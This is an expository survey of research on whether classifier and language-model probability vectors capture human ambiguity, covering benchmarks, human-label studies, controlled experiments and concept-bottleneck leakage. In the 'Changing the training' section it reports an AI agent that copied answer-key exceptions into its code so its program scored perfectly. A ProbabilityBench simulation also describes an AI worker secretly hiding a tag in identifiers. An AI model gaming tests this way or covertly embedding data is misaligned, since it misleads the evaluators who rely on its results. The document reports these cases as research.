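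The models in the top and middle rows have the same average distance, but only the middle one distinguishes disputed digits from clear ones. Its vectors are just too soft, while the top model's vectors are no better than a fixed average for the category.

At the other end of the scale, the votes themselves contain random error, so even a perfect model can't match them exactly. For the KL divergence, the size of this noise floor follows from the entropy estimates discussed earlier. If a model gives the true shares, its average divergence from a sample of votes is

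$$\text{true entropy} - \text{average entropy of the vote shares}$$

For a digit that divides readers 70 to 30, this is 0.61 − 0.51 = 0.10 nats with six votes, 0.21 nats with three, and 0.01 nats with 50. A divergence of 0.10 could therefore be excellent on a dataset with six labels per image and mediocre on CIFAR-10H.

Baan and colleagues estimated the noise floor by drawing 20 of the 100 votes for each ChaosNLI item, treating the resulting shares as a model's output, and measuring their distance from the shares of all 100. They did this twice. The KL divergence between the two histograms of distances was 0.004, while the divergence between one of them and RoBERTa's histogram was 0.69, or 0.61 after the temperature adjustment. The estimated floor is slightly too low because the 20 votes were among the 100 used as the standard. But this overlap has much too small an effect to explain the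 gap, so most of RoBERTa's error did not come from noisy votes.

Rank correlations have a ceiling below 1 if many inputs have the same human entropy, as happens when annotators are unanimous. If a share $t$ of the inputs has an entropy of exactly zero and the model gives every input a different entropy, the highest possible rank correlation is about

$$\sqrt{1-t^3}$$

The ceiling is 0.94 if half of the inputs have unanimous labels, 0.70 if 80% do, and 0.52 if 90% do. Noise in the entropies of the other inputs lowers it further.

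### Nineteen methods, one narrow range

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether methods for measuring uncertainty can find the images that people disagree about. They reimplemented 19 methods, including ensembles and evidential networks, and ran 18 on ImageNet, all starting from the same pretrained network. They ranked the validation images by each method's uncertainty and by the entropy of the ImageNet-ReaL labels.

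Almost all of the rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.46. These figures are on the high side, because Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 ways of turning each method's output into a single number and used the best.

Mucsányi and colleagues say the highest achievable correlation is unknown, so it is hard to judge how good 0.46 is. If only the images that no rater saw, about half of the total, have an entropy of zero, the ceiling is about 0.94, far above what the methods reach. If 90% of the images have an entropy of zero, the methods are already close to the ceiling. Because some methods were consistently better than others, Mucsányi and colleagues think there is room for improvement. The correlation is also hard to interpret because a high entropy in ImageNet-ReaL may reflect several visible objects rather than doubt.

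The benchmark also tested splitting uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part with the entropy identity. If the split works, an ambiguous but familiar image should have a high aleatoric part and a low epistemic one. But for all twelve methods that provide both parts, the two had a rank correlation of between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and for eleven of them the correlation was at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10.

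Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic scores is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are relatively rare in ImageNet and networks therefore learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this rarity accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. But images with a high score on one nearly always have a high score on the other, so a high "aleatoric" score from these methods is poor evidence that an image is ambiguous.

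The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. It detected artificially corrupted images best, partly because its developers' procedure tunes it on such corruptions, and its scores were unrelated to the annotators' entropy. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired it with the uncertainty of an ordinary network, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Using two separate methods may therefore work better than splitting one quantity into two parts.

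The results cover only two datasets and fully trained networks. On nine of thirteen tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 had little in common with the ranking on ImageNet, which suggests caution about small test sets.

### What people saw in the synthetic digits

Ambiguous-MNIST seems better suited to testing the ambiguity claim, but its soft labels came from a network. Pavlovic and colleagues checked these labels against human judgement and did the same for ordinary MNIST digits.

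Pavlovic and colleagues selected 3,045 images from MNIST and 2,484 from Ambiguous-MNIST. From each dataset they chose a mix of digits that a simple network learned easily and digits that it kept getting wrong or whose probabilities fluctuated during training. Their 480 annotators used the yes/no/unsure format described earlier, and between 3 and 10 people judged each image, about 6 on average. They excluded anyone who misread one of three plain check digits.

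The new majority label differed from the original one for about 3% of the MNIST digits and 33% of the synthetic ones. These rates apply only to the selected images. Careless answers probably don't explain the 33%, because the annotators agreed with one another much more than with the synthetic labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among annotators was 0.84, and agreement between their majority label and the synthetic one was 0.63. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that both figures are too high, because they leave out people who accepted more than one digit.

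The team then trained three small networks on different labels for the same images, repeating each run with six seeds. Earlier studies had compared human soft labels with a dataset's original labels, so any improvement could have come from correcting wrong labels as well as from capturing people's doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues separated these effects by also training on one-hot versions of the new majority labels. The table shows the KL divergence on test images between human soft labels and the output of LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks.

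| Training labels | MNIST, people agreed | MNIST, people disagreed | Synthetic, people agreed | Synthetic, people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original or synthetic | 0.18 | 2.21 | 0.53 | 1.61 |
| New majority labels | 0.18 | 1.66 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Human soft labels | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

On the disputed synthetic digits, one-hot labels from people produced a closer match to human disagreement than soft labels from a network. A soft target therefore helps here only if its weight is on the right digits. Soft labels from people reduced the divergence by almost half compared with human one-hot labels, to 0.48. Because only about six people judged each image, some of that must be noise in their answers, probably 0.1 or a little more.

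The columns for undisputed digits show that training on human soft labels hardly changed the divergence on those digits. This helps rule out the explanation that the networks just learned to produce softer vectors everywhere, which would have made them match undisputed digits less well. These networks distinguished disputed digits from undisputed ones, as the model in the middle row of the shuffling table does, and their vectors were also closer to the right size.

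Pavlovic and colleagues also correlated the networks' probability for the correct label with how often annotators answered "unsure". A strongly negative correlation means that the network was less confident where people were less sure. For LeNet on the synthetic digits, the rank correlation was −0.67 with human soft labels, −0.44 with majority labels and −0.08 with synthetic labels. On MNIST, it was −0.70 with soft labels and −0.46 with majority labels.

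These correlations are weaker evidence than the divergences because they come from the last five passes through the training data. The human soft labels already include the "unsure" answers at half weight, so a network that merely fitted its targets would show some of this correlation.

On the disputed digits, the LeNet trained on synthetic labels matched the synthetic labels 88% of the time, but matched the new majority human labels only 56% of the time. Testing it only on synthetic labels would have hidden this gap. The network trained on human soft labels matched the majority human labels 65% of the time. Researchers who use Ambiguous-MNIST to check a measure of ambiguity, as Yoon and Kim did for their evidential network, are therefore partly testing whether one network agrees with another. Pavlovic and colleagues also found 1,392 exact duplicates in the collection, some of which appeared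 in both the training and the test data.

The researchers caution that their results may not hold for complex photographs, medical images or text, because the digits are simple and the networks are small. A repeat on CIFAR-10S showed a similar pattern, but they regard it as preliminary. The finding about synthetic labels applies only to the method that produced these particular digits. People also differ in how readily they answer "unsure", and averaging their answers ignores this.

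### Language models and questions with several answers

A language model that answers open questions has no fixed list of categories, but researchers can still build a membership vector by sampling many answers to the same question, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating each group's share of the answers. The entropy of these shares is called semantic entropy, and many researchers use it to detect when a model doesn't know the answer.

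In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested such measures on questions with several correct answers. They built two datasets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553, and estimated how probable each correct answer should be by counting how often English Wikipedia states it. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 statements for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29.

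No annotators were involved, so these shares describe how often facts appear in text and not how people would answer. Two other large text collections gave similar shares, but Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach such frequencies with unlimited training data. (Tests with exactly known probabilities, such as *ProbabilityBench* (2026), belong to the next section.)

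They define a model's true epistemic uncertainty as the KL divergence of these shares from the model's own, and test how well common uncertainty measures rank questions by it. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of scores across six versions of three open models, except for disagreement, where the range is across the base and instruction-tuned trios. Each TriviaQA question has a single correct answer.

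| Measure | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Tomov and colleagues explain why the measures work on TriviaQA. If a question has one correct answer and the model gives no answer a probability above 0.55, the correct answer gets at most 0.55, so the divergence is at least −log 0.55, or 0.60 nats. A spread-out vector must therefore be partly wrong on such a question, but the same vector could be exactly right if several answers are correct.

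The paper also proves more generally that, with $K$ possible answers, any vector is compatible with a divergence of zero and with one of at least $\log K$. The divergence is zero if the vector equals the true shares. It is at least $\log K$ if the only true answer is the one the model gave its lowest probability, because that probability can't be more than $1/K$. The same reasoning applies to image classifiers, so no calculation on the vector alone can show how closely it matches readers' labels. For example, a vector of 0.55 for "4", 0.42 for "9" and 0.03 for "7" has a divergence of zero if readers split in those proportions, but 3.5 nats if every reader sees a 7.

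Measuring error as divergence from the Wikipedia counts is debatable for questions with more than one correct answer. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the counts give Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" 1% of the time has a divergence of about 0.9 nats, although it never gives a wrong answer.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid this problem by judging only whether each answer is acceptable. They also distinguish clear questions that have several good answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", from unclear questions, such as one that doesn't specify which war it means. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one without enough context to answer. They then tested 16 uncertainty measures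 on five models from 2024 and 2025.

The score measures how much the remaining answers improve when the most uncertain ones are removed. Perfect ordering scores 1 and random removal scores 0. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on average for questions with a single answer. It scored 0.43 on questions with several acceptable answers and 0.44 on a mix of unclear and single-answer questions. Asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.61 on single-answer questions but only 0.26 on questions with several acceptable answers. All 16 measures did worse on the several-answer questions and on the mix than on single-answer questions alone.

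Measured uncertainty was too high for questions with several good answers and too low for unclear questions. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four good answers, each gets 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39 nats, even though any of them would do. When a question was unclear, the models almost never asked for clarification and tended to answer one interpretation consistently, so their measured uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A spread-out vector of sampled answers may therefore come from a clear question, and a nearly one-hot vector from an unclear one. Goloburda and colleagues tested only question answering and did not include reasoning models, so newer systems may behave differently.

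Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, propose measuring a question's ambiguity without looking at answers. They ask a language model for possible clarifications, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups. For "When did the series The Office end?", the interpretations would include the American and the British series. This avoids two problems with sampled answers. Different interpretations can have the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. A model may also answer two wordings of the same question differently.

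Across three benchmarks, the best version of the paper's method gave an ambiguous question a higher score than a clear one 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best answer-based method and 50% for guessing.

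## What happens to the vector when the data or the training is changed on purpose?

A membership vector can match human disagreement for the wrong reason. Suppose a classifier's entropy is highest on smudged digits, which are also the digits readers disagree about most. The smudges may make the digits ambiguous. But smudged digits are also rare in the training set, so entropy may be high on all of them, including those every reader recognises. To test which explanation is right, a researcher can add several hundred smudged but legible digits to the training set and retrain the network. Entropy on legible smudged digits will fall if scarcity was the cause, while entropy on the digits readers disagree about will stay high if ambiguity was the cause.

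More generally, if a researcher changes how ambiguous the inputs are and keeps the training the same, the vectors should change to match. If the researcher changes the training and keeps the data the same, the vectors should stay roughly where they were. Some movement is harmless. Label smoothing, for example, shifts every vector by a known formula, but the difference between ambiguous and clear inputs should survive it. (Editing the vector itself is a different experiment, which tests whether the answer depends on the vector.)

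The changes have to be made one at a time. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. The examples are points from two crescent-shaped clouds, written out as text. Separate versions of the task have some labels flipped, a question at the border between the clouds, a different number of examples, or a question far from all the examples.

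### Inputs with known probabilities

The cleanest way to control ambiguity is to generate the data. *Assessing Deep Neural Networks as Probability Estimators* (2021) sets how common each class is and how its measurements are distributed, draws a training set, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the true probabilities for any input. Suppose 4s and 9s are equally common and one measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for 4s and on 2 for 9s. At a value of 0.8, the true vector is 0.60 for "4" and 0.40 for "9", and a trained network should output those probabilities.

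In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2021) took photographs of faces with known ages and gave each person an invented risk of a disease. In one version, the risk was the person's age divided by 100, so a 60-year-old had a true vector of 0.60 for "ill" and 0.40 for "healthy". They drew a label for each person from these probabilities and trained networks on the photographs and labels alone.

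They then changed only how the labels were supplied. When each photograph kept the same label throughout training, the predicted probabilities eventually collapsed to 0 or 1. When they drew a new label for every photograph at each pass through the data, the predictions had a typical (root mean square) error of 0.11. With fixed labels and early stopping, the error was 0.21. The faces and the risks were the same each time, so the collapse came from training repeatedly on one fixed label per face.

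In another version, the risk rose steeply from 0.10 at age 20 to 0.94 at age 40, and new labels reduced the error only from 0.25 to 0.23. This is probably because a small mistake in guessing someone's age now causes a large mistake in the risk. A photograph shows age only roughly, so even an ideal network would have some error by this measure.

### Random labels in a known ratio

Researchers can also make the labels uncertain without changing the images. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) replaces 10% to 50% of the training labels in two image collections with random labels. It then measures how much a network's epistemic score rises, although only the aleatoric uncertainty should have increased.

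A drawback of testing membership vectors with this kind of noise is that label smoothing can produce the same targets. If 10% of the labels change to any of ten categories at random, each image's original label keeps a probability of 0.91 and every other label gets 0.01. Label smoothing with a strength of 0.1 gives clean labels these same probabilities. An ideal network would therefore learn the same vectors whether the labels were uncertain or the training had smoothed them. Telling the two apart requires noise that affects some inputs and not others.

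In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reduced CIFAR-10 to two categories, animals and objects, and changed the label of each cat to "object" with a probability of 30%. They then trained a network until it fitted every training label. On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of the cats as objects and most other animals correctly, even though the labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

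An ideal vector for a cat would be 0.7 for "animal" and 0.3 for "object", and always answering "animal" would be most accurate. Nakkiran and Bansal say that the network behaves like a sampler, giving each label about as often as it occurred in training. They examined only the network's answers, not its softmax vectors. But a network that fits every training label usually has nearly one-hot vectors, so the 70/30 split can appear in its answers across a thousand cats but not in the vector for any one of them.

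### Cropped photographs

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023), in *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, tested the same methods on known uncertainty, on images with information removed, and on human disagreement. For each input, their networks compute a position in an internal space and a certainty, which measures how tightly the plausible positions cluster around it, rather than category memberships. The networks learn from pairs of similar and dissimilar inputs, without correct values for the certainty.

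For the test with known uncertainty, Kirchhof and his co-authors used two small networks with random weights to set the true position and certainty of every input. They trained other networks on data generated from these values and compared the certainties those networks estimated with the true ones.

For the other tests they used CIFAR-10H. They cropped test images to between 25% and 100% of their original width and height, enlarged the crops, and checked whether certainty fell as the crops got smaller. They also compared certainty with the entropy of the annotators' labels on uncropped images. The table shows the rank correlations for their method, MCInfoNCE, and for two older ones, with signs chosen so that higher is better.

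| Method | True certainty | Crop size | Annotators' entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCInfoNCE | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Expected likelihood kernel | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Hedged instance embeddings | −0.02 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

One method failed completely on the synthetic data, where the true uncertainty is known, but matched MCInfoNCE on real images. The method that did best on the synthetic data did worst on the real images. Either a method can score well on the cropping test with wrong certainty estimates, or results on the synthetic data don't reliably predict results on photographs. In either case, a method that succeeds on one test still needs to be checked on the other.

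The cropping result is also inflated, because Kirchhof and colleagues chose which version of each network to keep by its crop correlation on a separate set of images. They did not select for agreement with annotators, so the 0.29 is not inflated in this way, though it is a much weaker result.

MCInfoNCE could also get the size of the certainties wrong. When the true values were between 64 and 128, its estimates had a typical error of 125, mostly because they were too high. Their rank correlation with the true values was still 0.64.

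The correlation of 0.29 came from a network trained with labels that revealed which images were disputed, because each image's label was drawn anew from the annotators' answers every time the image was shown. Training with only the most common answer for each image gave a correlation of 0.24, and training with CIFAR-10's original labels gave 0.28. The network's lower certainty about disputed images therefore depended little on having the disagreement in its training labels.

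Pretraining was not the main source of the correlation between the vector's length and annotators' entropy. A network trained from scratch had a correlation of 0.31, against 0.33 for a pretrained one in the same comparison. Pretraining was another concern because the image experiments use the vector's length as the measure of certainty, and Kirchhof notes in his thesis that researchers now suspect this length is a by-product of cross-entropy training, the usual way to pretrain an image network.

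### Questions with exact answer probabilities

*ProbabilityBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives language models short memos about simulated cases and asks for the probability of an outcome. The outcome depends on facts the memo leaves out, but the exact probability given the memo can be calculated from the simulation's rules.

In one simulation, an AI worker has a confidential tag, which is a single letter, and gives each report a 16-letter identifier. Half the time, the worker secretly writes the tag at a fixed position in the identifier, and otherwise all the letters are random. Suppose a memo reveals only that the tag is one of $m$ neighbouring letters, and the letter at that position is one of them. A secret tag would produce that particular letter with probability $1/m$, and chance would produce it with probability 1/26. By Bayes' rule,

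$$P(\text{secret tag}) = \frac{1/m}{1/m+1/26} = \frac{26}{26+m}$$

This value is 0.96 if the memo gives the exact tag, 0.87 if it narrows the tag to four letters, and 0.76 if it narrows it to eight. Researchers can therefore rewrite one sentence to change a case's ambiguity by a known amount.

Another simulation, about whether a journal or conference accepts a paper, can be changed in two ways. The Bayes error, the share of cases that even an ideal predictor gets wrong, is 3.4% when the memo describes all eight qualities that affect the decision. Leaving the paper's novelty out of the memo raises it to 9.1%. The decision also includes a random adjustment that no memo mentions. Doubling the chance of an adjustment raises the Bayes error to 6.7%, while the memos stay the same.

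The benchmark also tests how more data affects the models' estimates. Models received up to 50 example memos with their outcomes before estimating probabilities for new cases, this time without the novelty ratings. For Jev, a model built to output probabilities, the average KL divergence from the exact answers fell from 0.248 nats with no examples to 0.203 with 50. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model, it rose from 0.199 to 0.411, which is worse than the roughly 0.36 a model would score by giving every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24%.

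It is risky to treat whatever uncertainty remains after adding data as ambiguity. Luna's estimates moved further from the exact probabilities, even though those probabilities stayed the same.

### Changing the training

Some changes to the training have to be made before it starts. Setting the smoothing strength to zero after training has no effect, because the smoothed targets have already shaped the network's weights. An experiment in *ProbabilityBench* illustrates the problem. An AI agent with access to the test answers wrote prediction programs for the simulated cases. One program looked up the answers in a file, and its accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the researchers reversed the labels in that file. Another program also scored 100%, but removing or reversing the file changed none of its predictions, because the agent had copied eleven exceptions from the file into the program's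 code.

Scoring the second program against the exact probability of each outcome did reveal the copying. Its expected accuracy was 96.2%, below the 98.2% that an ideal predictor could reach without seeing the answers.

The easiest change is to retrain with a new seed, which alters the initial weights and the order of the training images. If a vector changes a lot between seeds, it doesn't reflect only the image. Drawing new training sets changes more than a new seed does, which is why Jürgens and colleagues used it as the reference for evidential networks. Changing the temperature or smoothing strength shows whether a claim such as "this digit is more ambiguous than that one" depends on that setting.

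A more drastic change is to destroy what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test several methods for making saliency maps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Such a network has memorised its training labels and does no better than chance on new images.

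Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, did not change even when the weights were random, so they couldn't explain anything the network had learned. Two simpler methods passed both tests. With a third group of methods, a bird's outline remained visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Adebayo and colleagues note that an edge detector, which involves no training, produces pictures that look much like some saliency maps.

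A softmax vector passes the random-weights test almost automatically, since it is calculated from the weights. The test is more useful for claims based on many vectors, such as "entropy is higher on digits that people dispute". That might also be true of an untrained network. In some simple networks, halving an image's brightness halves all the raw scores, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature. Faint digits then get more even vectors even if the weights are random, and people may also find faint digits harder to read. So a researcher who reports a correlation with human disagreement should also report it for an untrained network and for one trained on shuffled labels.

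Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, since a vector that is spread out because of a high temperature will also change when the weights change.

### One design from start to finish

An experiment with 4s and 9s could use 10,000 training images, made up of 4,500 clear 4s, 4,500 clear 9s, and 1,000 in-between shapes from an image generator. A test set of 2,000 new images has the same proportions. The researcher labels each in-between training image at random, choosing "4" with probability 0.6 and "9" with probability 0.4. The shapes of these images don't predict their labels, so the best possible vector for each one is 0.60 for "4" and 0.40 for "9", with an entropy of 0.67 nats. Training uses one-hot labels without smoothing and stops when the held-out loss is lowest. The researcher repeats the experiment with five seeds and draws new labels each time.

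The same images can then be used to plant each rival cause on purpose:

- **Smoothing:** The researcher labels every in-between shape "4" and uses a smoothing strength of 0.8, which gives the labelled digit a target of 0.60.
- **Lack of data:** The researcher labels every in-between shape "4" but keeps only ten of them in the training set.
- **Memorised labels:** The researcher uses the random 60/40 labels and trains until the network fits all of them.

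The table shows what each cause predicts for new images.

| Cause | In-between shapes | Clear 4s | New seed and labels | More in-between shapes | Retraining without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | All near 0.60, 0.40 | Near 1, 0 | Small changes | Closer to 0.60, 0.40 | No change |
| Smoothing | All near 0.60, 0.40 | Near 0.60, 0.40 | Hardly any change | No change | Near 1, 0 |
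| Lack of data | Could be anything | Near 1, 0 | Possibly large changes | Near 1, 0 | No change |
| Memorised labels | About 60% near 1, 0 and 40% near 0, 1 | Near 1, 0 | Many shapes switch sides | Still near 1, 0 or 0, 1 | No change |

Suppose that in the five runs of the main experiment, the in-between test images average 0.58, 0.61, 0.59, 0.62 and 0.60 for "4". The mean is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.62. Some of this variation is unavoidable because each run draws its own 1,000 labels, and the share of "4" among them has a standard error of 0.015. If all five runs had used the same labels, they would have shared the same sampling error, and the interval would have been too narrow.

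A network that had memorised the labels would also give an average of 0.60, so the researcher has to check the individual vectors. Their entropies should average about 0.67 nats if the network has learned the ambiguity, and almost zero if it has memorised the labels. If the vectors for the clear 4s are nearly one-hot, the researcher can rule out smoothing as the explanation. If the vectors stay near 0.60 after the researcher adds more in-between shapes, a lack of data can be ruled out too.

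As a further check, the researcher can keep the images and change the label ratio to 75/25 and then to 90/10. The average for "4" should rise from 0.60 to 0.75 and then 0.90. With a smoothing strength of 0.2, it would rise from 0.58 to 0.70 and then 0.82, which is 0.8 times as fast. The researcher can therefore use the rate of change to measure how much the training has flattened real differences. If the average stays at 0.60 whatever the ratio, the vectors don't reflect the ambiguity.

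This design has only two categories, so a single gap between raw scores determines each vector, and changing the temperature never changes which of two images has the higher entropy. Testing for such a change requires at least three categories.

### Objections

**Constructed ambiguity may not resemble natural ambiguity.** Nakkiran and Bansal's cat images were clear to people, although their labels were inconsistent. Experiments with random labels therefore test whether a vector follows the frequency of labels in training, not whether it responds to the features that make people hesitate. *ProbabilityBench* has a similar limit, because its uncertainty comes from missing facts rather than sentences with two meanings.

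Images that look ambiguous create a different problem, because someone has to decide how ambiguous they are. In Ambiguous-MNIST, neural networks were used both to make that judgment and to select which digits to keep. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) objects that testing uncertainty measures on images selected with such a measure is circular, since the images may be unusually easy for similar measures and unusually hard for different ones. The paper proposes a rival way of generating ambiguous images, so it is not a neutral source, but the mismatch between the synthetic labels and people's answers supports its objection.

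**Removing information may make an input unfamiliar.** Kirchhof and colleagues chose cropping because they expected it to remove information without making images look unlike the training data. But a quarter-width crop, enlarged to full size, is blurry and may show only an ear, so the network could be uncertain because it has rarely seen such pictures. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) raises the same problem for noisy images, since noise might make the labels less predictable or only make the pattern harder to learn. Conversely, it notes that a network may have learned from its training data that compression marks go with uncertain labels, in which case its uncertainty about a compressed photograph would be aleatoric.

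A control could distinguish between these explanations. The researcher makes two crops of the same size from each photograph, one that cuts away mostly background and one that cuts away most of the animal. Both are equally enlarged and blurry, but only the second has lost the important information. If uncertainty rises equally for both, unfamiliarity is the better explanation. Including crops of every size in the training set would also help. *ProbabilityBench* avoids the problem because its example memos leave out the same facts as the test memos.

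**A vector that is stable across seeds may still be biased.** As with the pointed 4s, networks trained on the same lopsided collection can all make the same mistake. Nakkiran and Bansal prove some of their claims for a simple classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image. It has no random initial weights, so with fixed training data it always gives the same answer, even if the label it copies was a fluke.

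Using different network designs doesn't reveal a shared bias either if the networks all learn from the same labels. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the networks they had used to build Ambiguous-MNIST, trained new ones, and found high entropy on the ambiguous digits whichever design they used. But Pavlovic and colleagues found that the networks' agreement did not mean that people agreed with the labels. To find a shared bias, researchers have to change what the runs have in common, which usually means collecting new images or new labels.

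## Does the model use the vector it displays?

A vector can pass every test in the previous section without affecting the model's decision, because those tests only show where the spread comes from. To explain the model's uncertainty, the spread must also affect the decision, and whether it can depends first on where the vector is in the model.

A softmax vector is the model's output, and its largest entry is the answer by definition. Overwriting 0.55 with 0.40 by hand would change the answer from "4" to "9" without revealing anything about the network that computed the numbers. (The case is different if a larger system uses the output. If a sorting machine sends every digit with a top score below 0.60 to a human reader, the 0.55 really is the reason it sends this one.)

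In other models, the vector is a layer in the middle that the decision must pass through. If $m(x)$ is the vector for input $x$ and $f$ is the rest of the model, then

$$\text{answer} = f(m(x))$$

The model always gives the same answer for two inputs with the same vector, even if the inputs differ in other ways. But $f$ is now learned, so it may use the numbers in ways that don't match their names.

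A model can also compute the vector beside the decision. Both then start from the same internal activations $h(x)$:

$$\text{answer} = f(h(x)), \qquad m(x) = g(h(x))$$

Deleting $g$ would leave every answer unchanged, so we can't infer anything about the model's decision from it. Similarly, She and colleagues' classifier still works after they remove the temporary branches.

Some models combine these arrangements. They base the decision on both the vector and other information about the input from a side channel, so the vector can explain only part of the decision.

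### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes a vector of human-named properties and uses it to make a decision. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) discusses bird-recognition models in which one network computes scores for concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized" from a photograph, and a second network picks the species from those scores. Each score lies between 0 and 1, but the scores need not add up to 1. They can be soft, such as 0.7, or hard, meaning rounded to 0 or 1.

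There are three common ways to train the two networks. In independent training, the second network learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, the first network is finished before the second one learns from its scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the accuracy of the concepts counts.

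This design is appealing because a user can trace a decision to the concepts behind it, such as a pointed beak and red plumage for a parrot. This assumes that the score for "pointed beak" carries information only about the beak. Leakage occurs when the score also carries other information.

### Odd or even, judged by scores for 4 and 5

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage using images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They then trained a network to compute two scores, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct value of both was "no" for every image, so the correct values carried no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, trained to predict odd or even from the two scores alone, was right 69% of the time, compared with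 50% for guessing.

A soft score varies with the image's distance from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no", so two digits that are both clearly not 4s can get different "is 4" scores. An image's position along the direction in which the images vary most had a correlation of −0.72 with its "is 4" score and −0.67 with its "is 5" score. That position is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The second network used the rough version of this position contained in the two scores.

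The leakage occurred even though the concept network was trained separately, without odd or even labels. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage with meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through the space of images. With 100 of these concepts, soft scores predicted odd or even with 92% accuracy and hard values with 78%. Rounding therefore removes some of the extra information, but many hard concepts together can still describe an image in some detail.

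The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. On a synthetic dataset, predicting the answer from the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy, while predicting it from the network's scores gave 95.9%. Restricting the scores to between 0 and 1 reduced the accuracy from scores to 89.5%. High accuracy in the second network is therefore poor evidence that the named concepts matter for the task.

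The same kind of information makes a teacher's small probabilities useful for training a student network in distillation, but it can mislead a person who interprets each number only by its label.

### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that soft scores $\hat c$ carry about the answer $y$ beyond what the hard values $c$ carry:

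$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

The first term is the average entropy of the answer when only the hard values are known, and the second is the entropy that remains when the soft scores are known too.

They estimate it with a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups by asking a series of questions about them. The tree first uses only hard values. When these can't divide a group any further, the method checks whether a soft score can. If it divides a group into two parts that hold the shares $w_1$ and $w_2$ of its members, the estimated leakage is

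$$H - (w_1 H_1 + w_2 H_2)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answer in the whole group, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the entropies in the two parts.

If all 100 digits in a group have the hard value "no" for "is 4", and half of them are odd, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If 35 of the 50 digits with the lowest soft scores are odd, and 15 of the other 50 are odd, the entropy in each half is 0.61 nats, so the leakage is 0.08 nats. The minimum group size is the same for both kinds of question, so the soft scores can't appear informative just because the tree is allowed smaller groups.

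The definition also counts accurately reported doubt as leakage, which is a weakness for anyone interested in ambiguity. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for one class of points and easy to determine for the other. Uncertainty about the concept is therefore the best clue to the class. Hard values gave 52% accuracy, while soft scores gave nearly 100%. Under the formula, this difference would count as leakage even if the scores correctly measured doubt about the concept.

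In another of their datasets, the concept was easy to determine but irrelevant to the answer. Soft scores still gave 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for hard values. The extra accuracy came from information about the points' positions, not from uncertainty about the concept.

Lockhart and colleagues propose a way to keep the doubt and remove the leakage. They run the concept network many times with different neurons randomly switched off, round each prediction to "yes" or "no", and use the share of "yes" predictions as the score. This gave 95% accuracy on the data with real doubt and 50% on the data without it. In their version of the odd-or-even experiment, accuracy was also 50%, compared with 67% for ordinary soft scores. When they averaged the soft predictions without rounding them first, accuracy in that experiment was 65%, so most of the leakage remained.

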